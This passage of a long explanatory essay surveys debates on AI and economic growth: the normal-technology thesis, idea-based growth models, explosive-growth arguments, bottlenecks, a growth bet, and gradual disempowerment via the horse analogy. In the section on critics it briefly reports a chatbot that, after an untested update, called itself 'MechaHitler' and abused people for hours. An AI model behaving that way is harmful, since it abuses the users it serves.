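| Invention | The principles of electromagnetism | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | Motors suited to factory work | AI code editors | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | One motor replaces the steam engine | People build simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
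| Adaptation | Factories give every machine its own motor | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan thinks slow adoption will also slow innovation, because AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades to develop.

*AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes a similar argument about general-purpose technologies (the "GPTs" of the title). During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, many people claimed the internet had made the old economic rules obsolete. Economists who replied that such technologies take decades to have a large effect were basically right.

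That September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, at the end of a long causal chain, and that many limits on its power lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the problems this causes. A more capable AI model would not remove the obstacles to replacing that equipment. In law and scientific research, competition can also cancel out the gains. Neither side of a lawsuit is better off, for example, if AI helps both produce twice as many documents.

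Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on a given day. They accept that instant access has removed one cause of delay, since people who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer. But they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because most of the delay comes later.

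Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as a weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. This makes it hard to disagree with but limits how much it can predict. Nobody doubts that people have to use AI before it can change the economy. Their prediction that this change will take decades depends on how long each stage lasts, and for that they rely on the history of earlier technologies. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, adds that before ChatGPT most people would have considered a transformation within decades quite fast.

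Critics have disputed both the limits on how fast AI can spread and the historical comparison. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that safety concerns strongly limit how fast people adopt AI for high-stakes work. It cites an influential website that released an untested update to its chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and abused people for hours. This shows that a company can skip precautions when nothing forces it to take them. But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about areas such as medical devices, where regulators require precautions, so a chatbot on a social network is a poor test of their claim.

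*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the better objection that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones, so evidence of gradual adoption does not show that AI will end up like electricity. Narayanan seems to leave room for this. In Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, he called AI a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That comparison is surprising for anyone who expects growth to stay at 2 percent, because the Industrial Revolution, unlike electricity, changed the growth rate. The normal-technology view is mainly about how fast AI's effects will come and who controls them, and it doesn't imply any particular growth rate.

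Narayanan also said in the keynote that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. In the 2025 restatement, he and Kapoor had written that the thesis would hold even if AI could improve itself, and that the field was nowhere close to that. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did improve itself. By July 2026 the exception was part of the main argument, and Narayanan said that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously. He still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

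### Why growth has stayed near 2 percent

A steady trend is compatible with inventions that made no difference. It is also compatible with inventions that stopped growth from falling.

Jones's own theory favours the latter. In the models he rejected, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. He proposed a different equation:

*growth rate of knowledge = δ × L / A^(1 − φ)*

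*L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of knowledge and δ is a constant. φ measures how far past discoveries help or hinder new ones. If φ is less than 1, the denominator grows as knowledge accumulates, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth in knowledge. The growth rate stays constant only if *L* rises as fast as *A*^(1 − φ). Knowledge then grows at the growth rate of *L*, divided by (1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, for instance, the number of researchers has to grow by 1 percent a year to keep knowledge growing at 2 percent.

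Computer chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, a trend known as Moore's law. A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that by the 2010s each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Without that growing effort, the doubling would have slowed.

Something similar may be true of the whole economy. Jones divides American growth since the 1950s among its sources:

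| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More of the country's resources going into research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better allocation of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| A growing population, and so more people to find ideas | 0.3 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **2.0** |

Only population growth could raise living standards indefinitely, because the share of people in research cannot pass 100 percent and years of schooling have nearly stopped rising. Jones therefore thinks the long-run growth rate may be about 0.3 percent, or lower if populations shrink, though he warns that the numbers are uncertain. There are already signs of a slowdown. Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent a year from 2003 to 2022.

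Jones suggests that a new general-purpose technology every few decades may be what kept growth at 2 percent, and that AI may be the latest. If so, AI could have a large effect without changing the American growth trend. After fifty years, an economy growing at 2 percent a year is 2.7 times its original size, while one growing at 0.3 percent is only 1.16 times as large. If AI accounted for that difference, people's incomes would be more than twice what they would have been without it.

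This explanation relies on a coincidence. Research, education and the other factors changed at different speeds, yet their effects would have had to add up to growth of roughly 2 percent a year for decade after decade. In 1995 Jones found it miraculous that such changes might cancel out. The wide confidence interval means that growth may have been less steady than it looks, which makes the coincidence less puzzling but also makes the trend a less reliable guide to the future.

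Studies of single inventions don't settle the question. Nobody knows, for example, how fast the American economy would have grown over a century without electricity. Crafts notes that growth accounting measures how much of past growth came through a technology, but cannot show how much slower growth would have been without that technology, because people might have put their money and effort into something else. Fogel did compare the railways with an alternative, but he held the rest of the economy fixed.

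### A technology that does research

The steam engine, the electric motor and the computer all made researchers more productive, but people still had to have the ideas, so growth in Jones's equation is limited by population. AI that could do the whole job of a researcher would remove this limit, because *L* would then depend on how many computers people build. The reason to expect steady 2 percent growth would no longer hold, and the models with automated research address what growth would do instead.

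The steady trend of the past 150 years is good evidence about inventions that people use to produce goods, and reasonable evidence about tools that help people invent. It is hardly any evidence about machines that invent by themselves, since the period contains no examples of them. Kishtainy would draw this distinction less sharply, because he thinks each industrial revolution brought a new "method of invention" and that AI is another. On his view, a partly automated laboratory would be the next step in a long series.

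Jones accepts that growth could rise if AI partly or fully replaced people in finding ideas, but he notes that automation has been under way since the Industrial Revolution and has not sped up American growth in the past 150 years. Kishtainy also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who tested for signs of an approaching economic singularity and found that most of the conditions were far from met. Much of the economy still consists of physical work, such as cutting hair and looking after toddlers.

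Automated research would have shortened some of the delays in electrification more than others. AI in 1890 might have worked out the design of a single-storey factory with a motor on every machine within days, but it would not have given the owner of a sound steam-powered mill much reason to replace it.

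## The view that AI will start another acceleration

People who expect explosive growth accept Jones's point that growth depends on how many people are looking for ideas. They add that for most of history, the number of people also depended on growth. Better farming fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth sped up. The acceleration stopped when richer families began having fewer children. AI might start it again, because a growing economy can build more computers to run AI that looks for ideas.

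### How population and ideas sped each other up

The economist Michael Kremer put this feedback into equations in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A simple version has three. The first describes production:

*Y = A × P^α*

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *P* is population. α is a number between 0 and 1, which means that doubling the population less than doubles output, because the amount of land stays the same. The second equation is the Malthusian one, in which income per person always returns to a subsistence level, *s*:

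*Y / P = s*

Together they determine how many people a given technology can feed. If α is 0.5, a 10 percent improvement in technology supports 21 percent more people, who are all as poor as before. The third equation describes invention:

*growth rate of A = c × P*

Here *c* is each person's contribution to the growth of technology. Only one family can farm a field, but everyone can use an idea at once, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Combining all three gives

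*growth rate of P = c × P / (1 − α)*

The growth rate is proportional to the size of the population. Suppose that 100 million people grow by 0.1 percent a year:

| Population | Growth per year | Years until it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.1% | 500 |
| 200 million | 0.2% | 250 |
| 400 million | 0.4% | 125 |
| 800 million | 0.8% | 63 |
| 1,600 million | 1.6% | 31 |

Output doubles at the same dates as the population, since income per person does not change. At a steady 0.1 percent a year, every doubling would take 693 years. Growth is called hyperbolic when its percentage rate rises with the size of the economy. The doubling times in the table add up to about 969 years, and each further doubling would take half as long as the last. The total therefore approaches 1,000 years but never passes it, so the population would be infinite by then. One of the equations has to stop being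 true before that happens.

Kremer found that world population grew faster as it got larger for most of the past million years, though historians dispute whether the ancient estimates are good enough to show this. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest region, Eurasia and Africa combined, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is what his theory predicts, but there are only a few such regions, and they also differed in crops, animals and climate.

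His third equation assumes that ideas never get harder to find. Jones's estimates suggest that they do get harder to find, which weakens the feedback but doesn't necessarily stop it. In the example above, doubling technology quadruples the population, so growth accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than four times as much research as the one before.

### A smooth curve or a series of jumps

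David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. His model also allows for random shocks, so output can rise above or fall below the curve. The curve reaches infinity in 2047. Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on explosive growth, says the date is so close because annual world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. If this pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent within decades.

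The economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into separate eras. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted three "growth modes", each with its own steady rate:

| Mode | Years for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | – |
| Farming | 909 | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 | 144 times |

If a fourth mode sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double every nine to sixteen days. That forecast is very sensitive to its starting point, a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never sustained. At its actual growth rate of about 3 percent a year, the economy doubles in 23 years, and the same speedup would cut that to five to nine weeks. Hanson noted that each earlier mode had multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next began. He thought this weakly suggested that a new mode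 might appear within a century.

A century of steady growth needs explaining under Roodman's model but not under Hanson's. Roodman's curve implies that growth should have kept rising through the twentieth century, and it did not. In Hanson's model, growth is steady until the next mode begins, so steady growth is no evidence against a jump. This also makes Hanson's forecast hard to test, and the forecast relies on a pattern with only two transitions. Neither model includes AI, so using either one to predict AI's effects requires knowing what caused the past accelerations.

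### Why the feedback stopped, and how AI could restart it

Davidson attributes the end of accelerating growth to the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones as countries get richer, which he dates to around 1880. Before then extra output led to more people, but afterwards parents had fewer children as incomes rose, so a larger economy no longer produced more inventors. The timing fits the richest countries, where growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, although world population growth kept speeding up until the 1960s.

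The number of AI systems that could replace human workers would not depend on how many children people have. Clancy (2026), in *What if we could automate invention?*, shows how much this matters by imagining a civilisation that advances in steps. Each step multiplies the civilisation's energy use by ten and takes twice as much inventing as the last. If people do the inventing and their number doubles every century, every step takes a century. If robots do the inventing, and the civilisation can build ten times as many of them after each step, each step takes a fifth as long as the last, because it is twice as hard but has ten times as many inventors working on it. The first step takes 100 years, the second takes 20, the third takes 4, and the fourth takes less than one.

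Clancy calls his assumptions simple and unrealistic. He also stresses that growth keeps accelerating only if robots can do *all* of the inventing. If people still have to do a sufficiently important part of it, growth stays steady.

Some steps in this argument have much better historical support than others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| More people brought faster technical progress | History, with poor early data and few separate regions to compare |
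| Higher output raised population before the nineteenth century | History |
| Smaller families ended the acceleration | History for the timing, theory for the cause |
| A larger economy can build more computers | History |
| AI can do nearly all human work, including research | No precedent |
| More AI workers would then make growth accelerate | Theory alone |

Davidson also asked whether economists had good theoretical reasons to expect steady growth until 2100. Most of the long-range forecasts he looked at assumed that technology would improve at a constant rate. Theories that explain steady growth usually work only if some parameter has one exact value. In Jones's equation, for example, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth only if φ is exactly 1. At 0.99 growth slowly fades, and at 1.01 it eventually explodes. Jones avoids this by assuming that the number of researchers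 keeps growing. Davidson thought there was about a 75 percent chance that theories like Jones's explain recent growth.

If those theories are right, growth will slow as population growth does, unless machines take over the research. Davidson therefore thought stagnation and explosive growth were both plausible this century. He gave more weight to the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the accelerating trend for later decades.

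The economists in the best survey he could find did not expect another acceleration. On average they expected income per person to grow by 2.1 percent a year until 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth would average less than 5 percent a year. However, the organisers had shown them growth data only for the twentieth century, and had not asked about explosive growth or advanced AI.

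### Three ways to reach 30 percent

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, examined the arguments in more detail in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They counted growth as explosive if world output was at least 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound after a disaster does not count. They found three ways that AI could cause such growth.

The increasing-returns argument is Kremer's feedback with AI in place of people. If an economy doubles its machines, including its AI workers, it produces twice as much with the same technology. If it also doubles its spending on research, the extra research eventually improves technology by about 25 percent, on the estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use. Output is then 2.5 times as large although inputs only doubled, which leaves more to reinvest in the next round. Growth would still accelerate if doubling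 the machines alone raised output by only a little more than 60 percent.

**A fast-growing workforce.** AI could also bring explosive growth without any technical progress. Human workers take about twenty years to raise and train, whereas an economy can build AI workers as fast as it can pay for them. In this model growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

*cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000*

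where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. From the price of AI chips in 2023 and a rough estimate of how much computation the brain does, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000. The economy would then have to save about 20 percent of its output, which is normal for a rich country. At $50,000 per worker, it would have to save 46 percent.

The formula treats wear and tear as negligible, which is a strange assumption about computers. The paper's own cost estimate assumes a chip lasts three years, so an economy would have to replace a large part of its AI workforce every year before the workforce could grow. More importantly, a computer that performs as many operations as a brain can do a worker's job only if suitable software exists.

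Automation might make the economy much larger without permanently changing its growth rate. A tenfold rise in output would mean average growth of 26 percent a year if it took ten years, and 6 percent if it took forty. Growth could accelerate this way without runaway feedback, but only if companies automated very quickly.

Erdil and Besiroglu then assessed nine objections:

- Governments might restrict AI.
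- Land, energy or some other input that people cannot easily increase might hold back production.
- Automation might be slow.
- Developers might not be able to make AI do what they want.
- Research might be harder than expected.
- Official statistics might miss the gains.
- Customers might prefer things made by people.
- Earlier technological revolutions did not speed up growth.
- The laws of physics limit how large an economy can get.

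They thought most of these objections were unlikely to be decisive. Physical limits, for example, apply to any economy, but people who raise this objection rarely work out how much growth could happen before those limits are reached. They took regulation more seriously. It could prevent explosive growth, but probably only if countries kept cooperating for a long time while AI became cheaper to train. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

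The objection that earlier revolutions, such as electricity and computers, did not make growth accelerate again is weaker than it sounds. If growth stopped accelerating because higher output no longer led to more workers, those technologies could not have restarted the acceleration, since neither could replace most workers. But this reply works only if the theory is right. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, Clancy warned that a model becomes less trustworthy the further conditions move from those it was built to explain.

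Besiroglu replied that acceleration is something of a historical norm, and that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up. Their experience shows that a country can build factories, roads and power stations fast enough to grow that quickly. But those countries were mostly adopting technology that already existed, and the richest economies have nobody to copy.

### Bottlenecks

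The objection that economists have developed furthest since 2023 is that tasks AI cannot do would limit growth. A building firm with free, unlimited architectural drawings can still build houses only as fast as its electricians can wire them. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or "weak links". Aghion, Jones and Jones used this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to explain how growth could stay so steady through two centuries of automation, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip.

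How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of one still produces a finite output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the effect of making some tasks unlimited and free:

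*new output / old output = (1 / (1 − share))^(σ / (1 − σ))*

The *share* is the fraction of GDP that those tasks account for today. It is about 2 percent for software and about a third for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. The last column of the table shows how much the cognitive gain would add to growth if it arrived over ten years.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work | Extra growth per year for ten years |
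|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 1.4 points |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 4.1 points |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 13 points |

That last column shows much of the disagreement about explosive growth. All three rows assume that AI can do every cognitive task perfectly, yet the results range from a good decade of growth to something close to an explosion. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which puts the total gain from unlimited cognitive work at less than a fifth. But the formula holds everything else constant, so it leaves out robots, extra investment, and office workers who move into the jobs that AI cannot do.

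History gives some support to a low σ. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that each of us has about 100 million times more transistors on our desktop than people had in the 1970s, yet we are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate very fast, but people still have to decide what to calculate. This is good evidence about computers as tools, but weaker evidence about AI that could make those decisions too, because such AI would remove the bottleneck Jones describes.

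In a March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth, including the automation of research. In one version, AI continues the pattern of American automation since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

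Even that explosion is slower than the feedback alone would make it. In a simple hyperbolic equation,

*years until output is infinite = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g)*

where *g* is the initial growth rate and Φ is the strength of the feedback, which has to be above 1 for growth to explode. The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent and a Φ of 2.06, so the equation gives about 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40, because people are still doing the last few tasks.

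Even in the slow version, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, although it takes centuries to get there. Its Φ is 0.95, just below the point at which growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti also tried one version in which AI eventually does every task and another in which 3 percent of tasks always need people. The results of these two versions are indistinguishable for the first 75 years but end up completely different.

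Their history of automation is also uncertain. They asked a ChatGPT research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". By these estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in American private business. If the true pace of automation was half the estimated pace, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

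People who expect faster growth mostly object to the assumed pace of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI optimists disagree largely because economists take weak links so seriously. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) responds to a later draft in which the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

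Other models predict rapid growth with much less automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and can exceed 30 percent a year when AI does roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. The result surprised even the researchers who built the model. Jones himself co-authored the Anthropic Institute scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, in which growth reaches 15 percent in 2030 if AI is doing almost half of today's cognitive work. Small changes in the assumptions of growth models lead to very different predictions.

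Jones calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects it to be slow, because nearly all of the weak links have to be fixed first. He also warns that, by the same logic, the dangers could come sooner, since one broken link can do a lot of damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it made anyone much richer.

### Five assumptions and a bet

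The best recent case against explosive growth in the near future is the September 2026 essay by Moll and Imas. It responds to people in the AI industry such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and his colleague Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s.

Moll and Imas can get a growth explosion from a textbook model by letting machines replace workers. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would require five things to be true together:

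1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The assumption about spending is probably the least obvious. An economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by how much people spend on each. If automated industries grow by 30 percent a year, the rest grow by 2 percent, and each group gets half of all spending, the economy grows by 16 percent. But automation also lowers prices, and people may spend the savings on childcare, housing or a meal served by a human waiter. The bottleneck problem would then appear in the national accounts as a fall in the automated industries' share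 of spending, which slows overall growth. If that share fell to a tenth, the economy would grow by only 4.8 percent, even with automated industries still growing by 30 percent.

Growth of 4.8 percent is also within the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. They say the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

The five requirements are not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would probably also automate other work faster. Multiplying their separate probabilities therefore makes the outcome look too unlikely. If each had a 70 percent chance, for example, multiplying would give only a 17 percent chance of meeting all five. It is also debatable whether all five are necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of a fast-growing workforce, output grows by 30 percent a year while technology stands still, so research does not have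 to be automated. The model does need AI to replace workers throughout the economy, which makes the speed and breadth of automation the most important point of disagreement.

Of the two, only Moll has bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent a year through 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets the terms: he and Andrew Ho will pay $240,000 if growth reaches that rate, and the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen will pay $60,000 if it does not. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession cannot win the bet. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics start counting AI systems.

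At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of explosive growth by 2033 is 20 percent. The bet is a weaker test of whether 4 to 5 percent is the right baseline, because Moll would still win if American income per person grew by 12 percent every year from 2026 to 2033 and more than doubled.

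## The view that past gains depended on human labour

Over the past two centuries, ordinary people became richer, healthier and freer as technology improved. Employers and governments relied on them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and some writers think this is why ordinary people gained so much. These writers worry that if AI can do that work instead, the economy could keep growing while most people receive less of what it produces and have less say in how it is run.

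The argument has three premises:

1. Employers and governments served ordinary people largely because they needed them.
2. AI could make most human labour unnecessary.
3. People whose labour nobody needs could not protect themselves in other ways, such as by owning capital or voting.

### Why rulers came to share power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also in a way that is easy to overlook, because institutions cannot run without them. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumers, who mostly spend what they earn, account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxes, educated workers and soldiers, which encouraged them to build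 schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse orders.

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) applies similar reasoning to democracy. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Trends that last two centuries can easily reverse. Witch-hunting took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth, and democracy in ancient Greece died out after a few hundred years.

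Garfinkel then turns to a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites resist democracy because voters may take their wealth. Their resistance weakens if they fear voters less or fear a revolt more. Industrialisation had both effects, and Garfinkel expects widespread automation to undo them:

| | Farming economy | Industrial economy | Widespread automation |
|---|---|---|---|
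| Wealth of the elite | Land, which is easy to divide | Factories, which are hard to divide and can move abroad | Investments, which the state can redistribute with little disruption |
| Benefit to the elite of educating people | Small | Large | None |
| Ways for ordinary people to apply pressure | Revolts by scattered farmers | Urban crowds, strikes and refusing to fight in mass armies | Few, if machines can do the work and suppress protests |

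He suggests that democracy may flourish only in the "valley" between industrialisation and automation. If states still exist in a thousand years, he thinks there is about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live in proper democracies. He also warns that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm, and that this one ignores culture.

The long-run trend is weak evidence on its own. Christianity and Islam have kept spreading for far more than two centuries, and nobody has counted how often trends of this kind reverse. The argument depends more on the theory about labour, but rulers do not always share power with the people they need. They depended on farmers for nearly all of those 5,000 years and gave them almost no power. Plantation owners in the Americas enslaved people because they needed workers. British real wages stagnated in the early Industrial Revolution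 even though factories needed workers, whereas wages rose after the Black Death, when workers were scarce. People seem to gain power when they can withhold something that their rulers or employers cannot get elsewhere.

Pre-industrial history fits this narrower claim better. According to a 2022 summary of David Stasavage's book *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, rulers who could not find out what their subjects produced had to rely on local notables to collect taxes, and often had to consult them in return. Rulers with a strong bureaucracy could tax people without their cooperation and so rule as autocrats. In Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), Stasavage says that early forms of democracy arose independently in many societies, including the Huron of North America. Democracy is therefore older than Garfinkel's figures for states imply, though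 it seems to have been weakest where rulers could manage without people's help.

If Stasavage is right, citizens could lose influence well before AI replaces most workers. A government with cheap surveillance and automated administration would no longer need much cooperation from citizens to monitor and tax them.

### What happened to horses

The horse is the best-known precedent for a workforce that is no longer needed. The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses in 1966. American farms, cities and armies still depended on horses in 1910, after decades of rapid technical progress, but hardly used them by 1960. Leontief expected human workers to become unnecessary too. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982, which seemed to support his prediction, but it has generally been far lower since, and most economists now dismiss the comparison.

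They may be too quick to do so, because for a long time new technology helped horses in the same ways it has helped people. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay by Tim H on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from England. A horse can pull about 50 times as much weight along a canal as along a road, so some observers expected canals to put horses out of work. But canals made transport so much cheaper that people sent far more goods, and overall demand for horses held up. Railways later destroyed the long-distance coach trade. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one by 1833. However, passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

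The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million by 1920, according to Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse*. The number had fallen 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960. Individual farms replaced their horses gradually. Early tractors could plough but were too big and clumsy to weed between growing crops, and the first general-purpose tractor did not appear until 1924. Even in 1940, more than half of farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Tractors and trucks kept taking over the remaining tasks until horses had no other work to move to.

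Someone in 1910 who extrapolated seventy years of growth in horse numbers would have been badly wrong about 1950. Human wages follow a similar pattern in a simplified simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, rising while machines take over more tasks, then collapsing shortly before machines can do everything. If the simulation is right, two centuries of rising wages are weak evidence of what would happen under nearly complete automation.

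### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Many economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning the one at which they are least bad relative to machines. In 2015 Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote that the law of comparative advantage strongly suggests most workers will still have useful tasks, however capable robots become. A World Economic Forum article (2015) replaced "workers" with "horses" in their argument to show that it would have sounded just as convincing a century earlier.

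Tim H explains the problem with an example. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (one ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, because it gives up only 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10. A farmer with 3 acres to plough should have the horse plough one of them, which frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles.

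The horse is then worth whatever the farmer can earn by hauling those 10 ton-miles. If that comes to $1 a day and the horse costs $1.20 to keep, the farmer is better off without it. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do, but the horse may still earn less than its keep.

Tractors also reduced demand for hay, whose price fell by half between 1910 and 1930, making horses cheaper to feed. The costs of stables, vets and the farmer's own time did not fall in the same way. Workers who accept lower pay may still be replaced too. Commonweal quotes the columnist Eduardo Porter, who wrote that smaller oat rations might have delayed the horse's replacement but would not have prevented it.

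People have an advantage that horses lacked, because they can use better tools. In a comment on his essay, Tim H sketches a model of whether this would be enough. One version is

*output = A × H^α × L^(1 − α) + B × R*

*L* is the number of workers, *H* is the equipment they use and *R* is the stock of machines that work without people. *A* and *B* measure how productive each method is, and α is usually about a third. Investors put money into whichever kind of equipment pays more, so when robots improve, they spend less on tools for people. The resulting wage is proportional to

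*(A / B^α)^(1 / (1 − α))*

If robots become 10 percent more productive every year, people working with tools must become a little over 3 percent more productive every year for wages to hold steady. If those people's productivity grows by only 1.5 percent a year, wages fall by about 2.5 percent a year and halve in 27 years, even though total output keeps growing. The results are harsh because the model assumes that robots and people make exactly the same product.

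In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) rejects that assumption. He thinks engines were perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. He may well be right about current AI, but early tractors were not perfect substitutes for horses either. In a 1915 sales booklet, a tractor company told farmers they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs.

Tabarrok's stronger point is that people own AI systems and will spend some of the profits on goods and services from other people. Most of the jobs horses still do, such as racing and pony rides, require an actual horse. Customers will probably want an actual person for many more jobs, such as listening to their problems or teaching their children. But the number of these jobs, and how well they pay, would depend on how much the owners of AI choose to spend on them.

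Growth figures would not show whether workers were becoming redundant, as horses did. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI always raises output per worker, but it raises wages only if AI complements labour. A falling labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, is not a reliable warning either, because a smaller share of a larger economy can still be more money. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it studied, technology that reduced the labour share would have raised wages. Falling real wages while output keeps rising would be a much clearer sign.

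### Owners and voters

The comparison with horses is weakest on politics and property. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* pointed out in 2015 that people can vote for policies that spare them the same fate, and most later writers agree. RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses* accepts the economic side of the comparison but says that people, unlike horses, can decide who benefits.

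There would be enough money for a generous policy. Suppose workers now earn 60 percent of output, and automation makes the economy ten times as large but reduces wages to zero. A government could replace every lost wage by taxing and redistributing 6 percent of the new output. The difficulty is that it might have no reason to do so.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people as a group would not lose economic power, because if machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own the machines. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent. The reply accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so it expects power to become concentrated among a few people. It guesses that a world in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers want, is about ten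 times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no shares. It also depends on people continuing to own most capital, even if AI systems could earn their own money. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author expected the assumptions about AI rights to fail first.

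Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate the proposal to tax AI and share the proceeds. They think it would move the problem from the economy to politics. A government funded by taxing its citizens has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. If citizens instead depend on government payments, the government has leverage over them.

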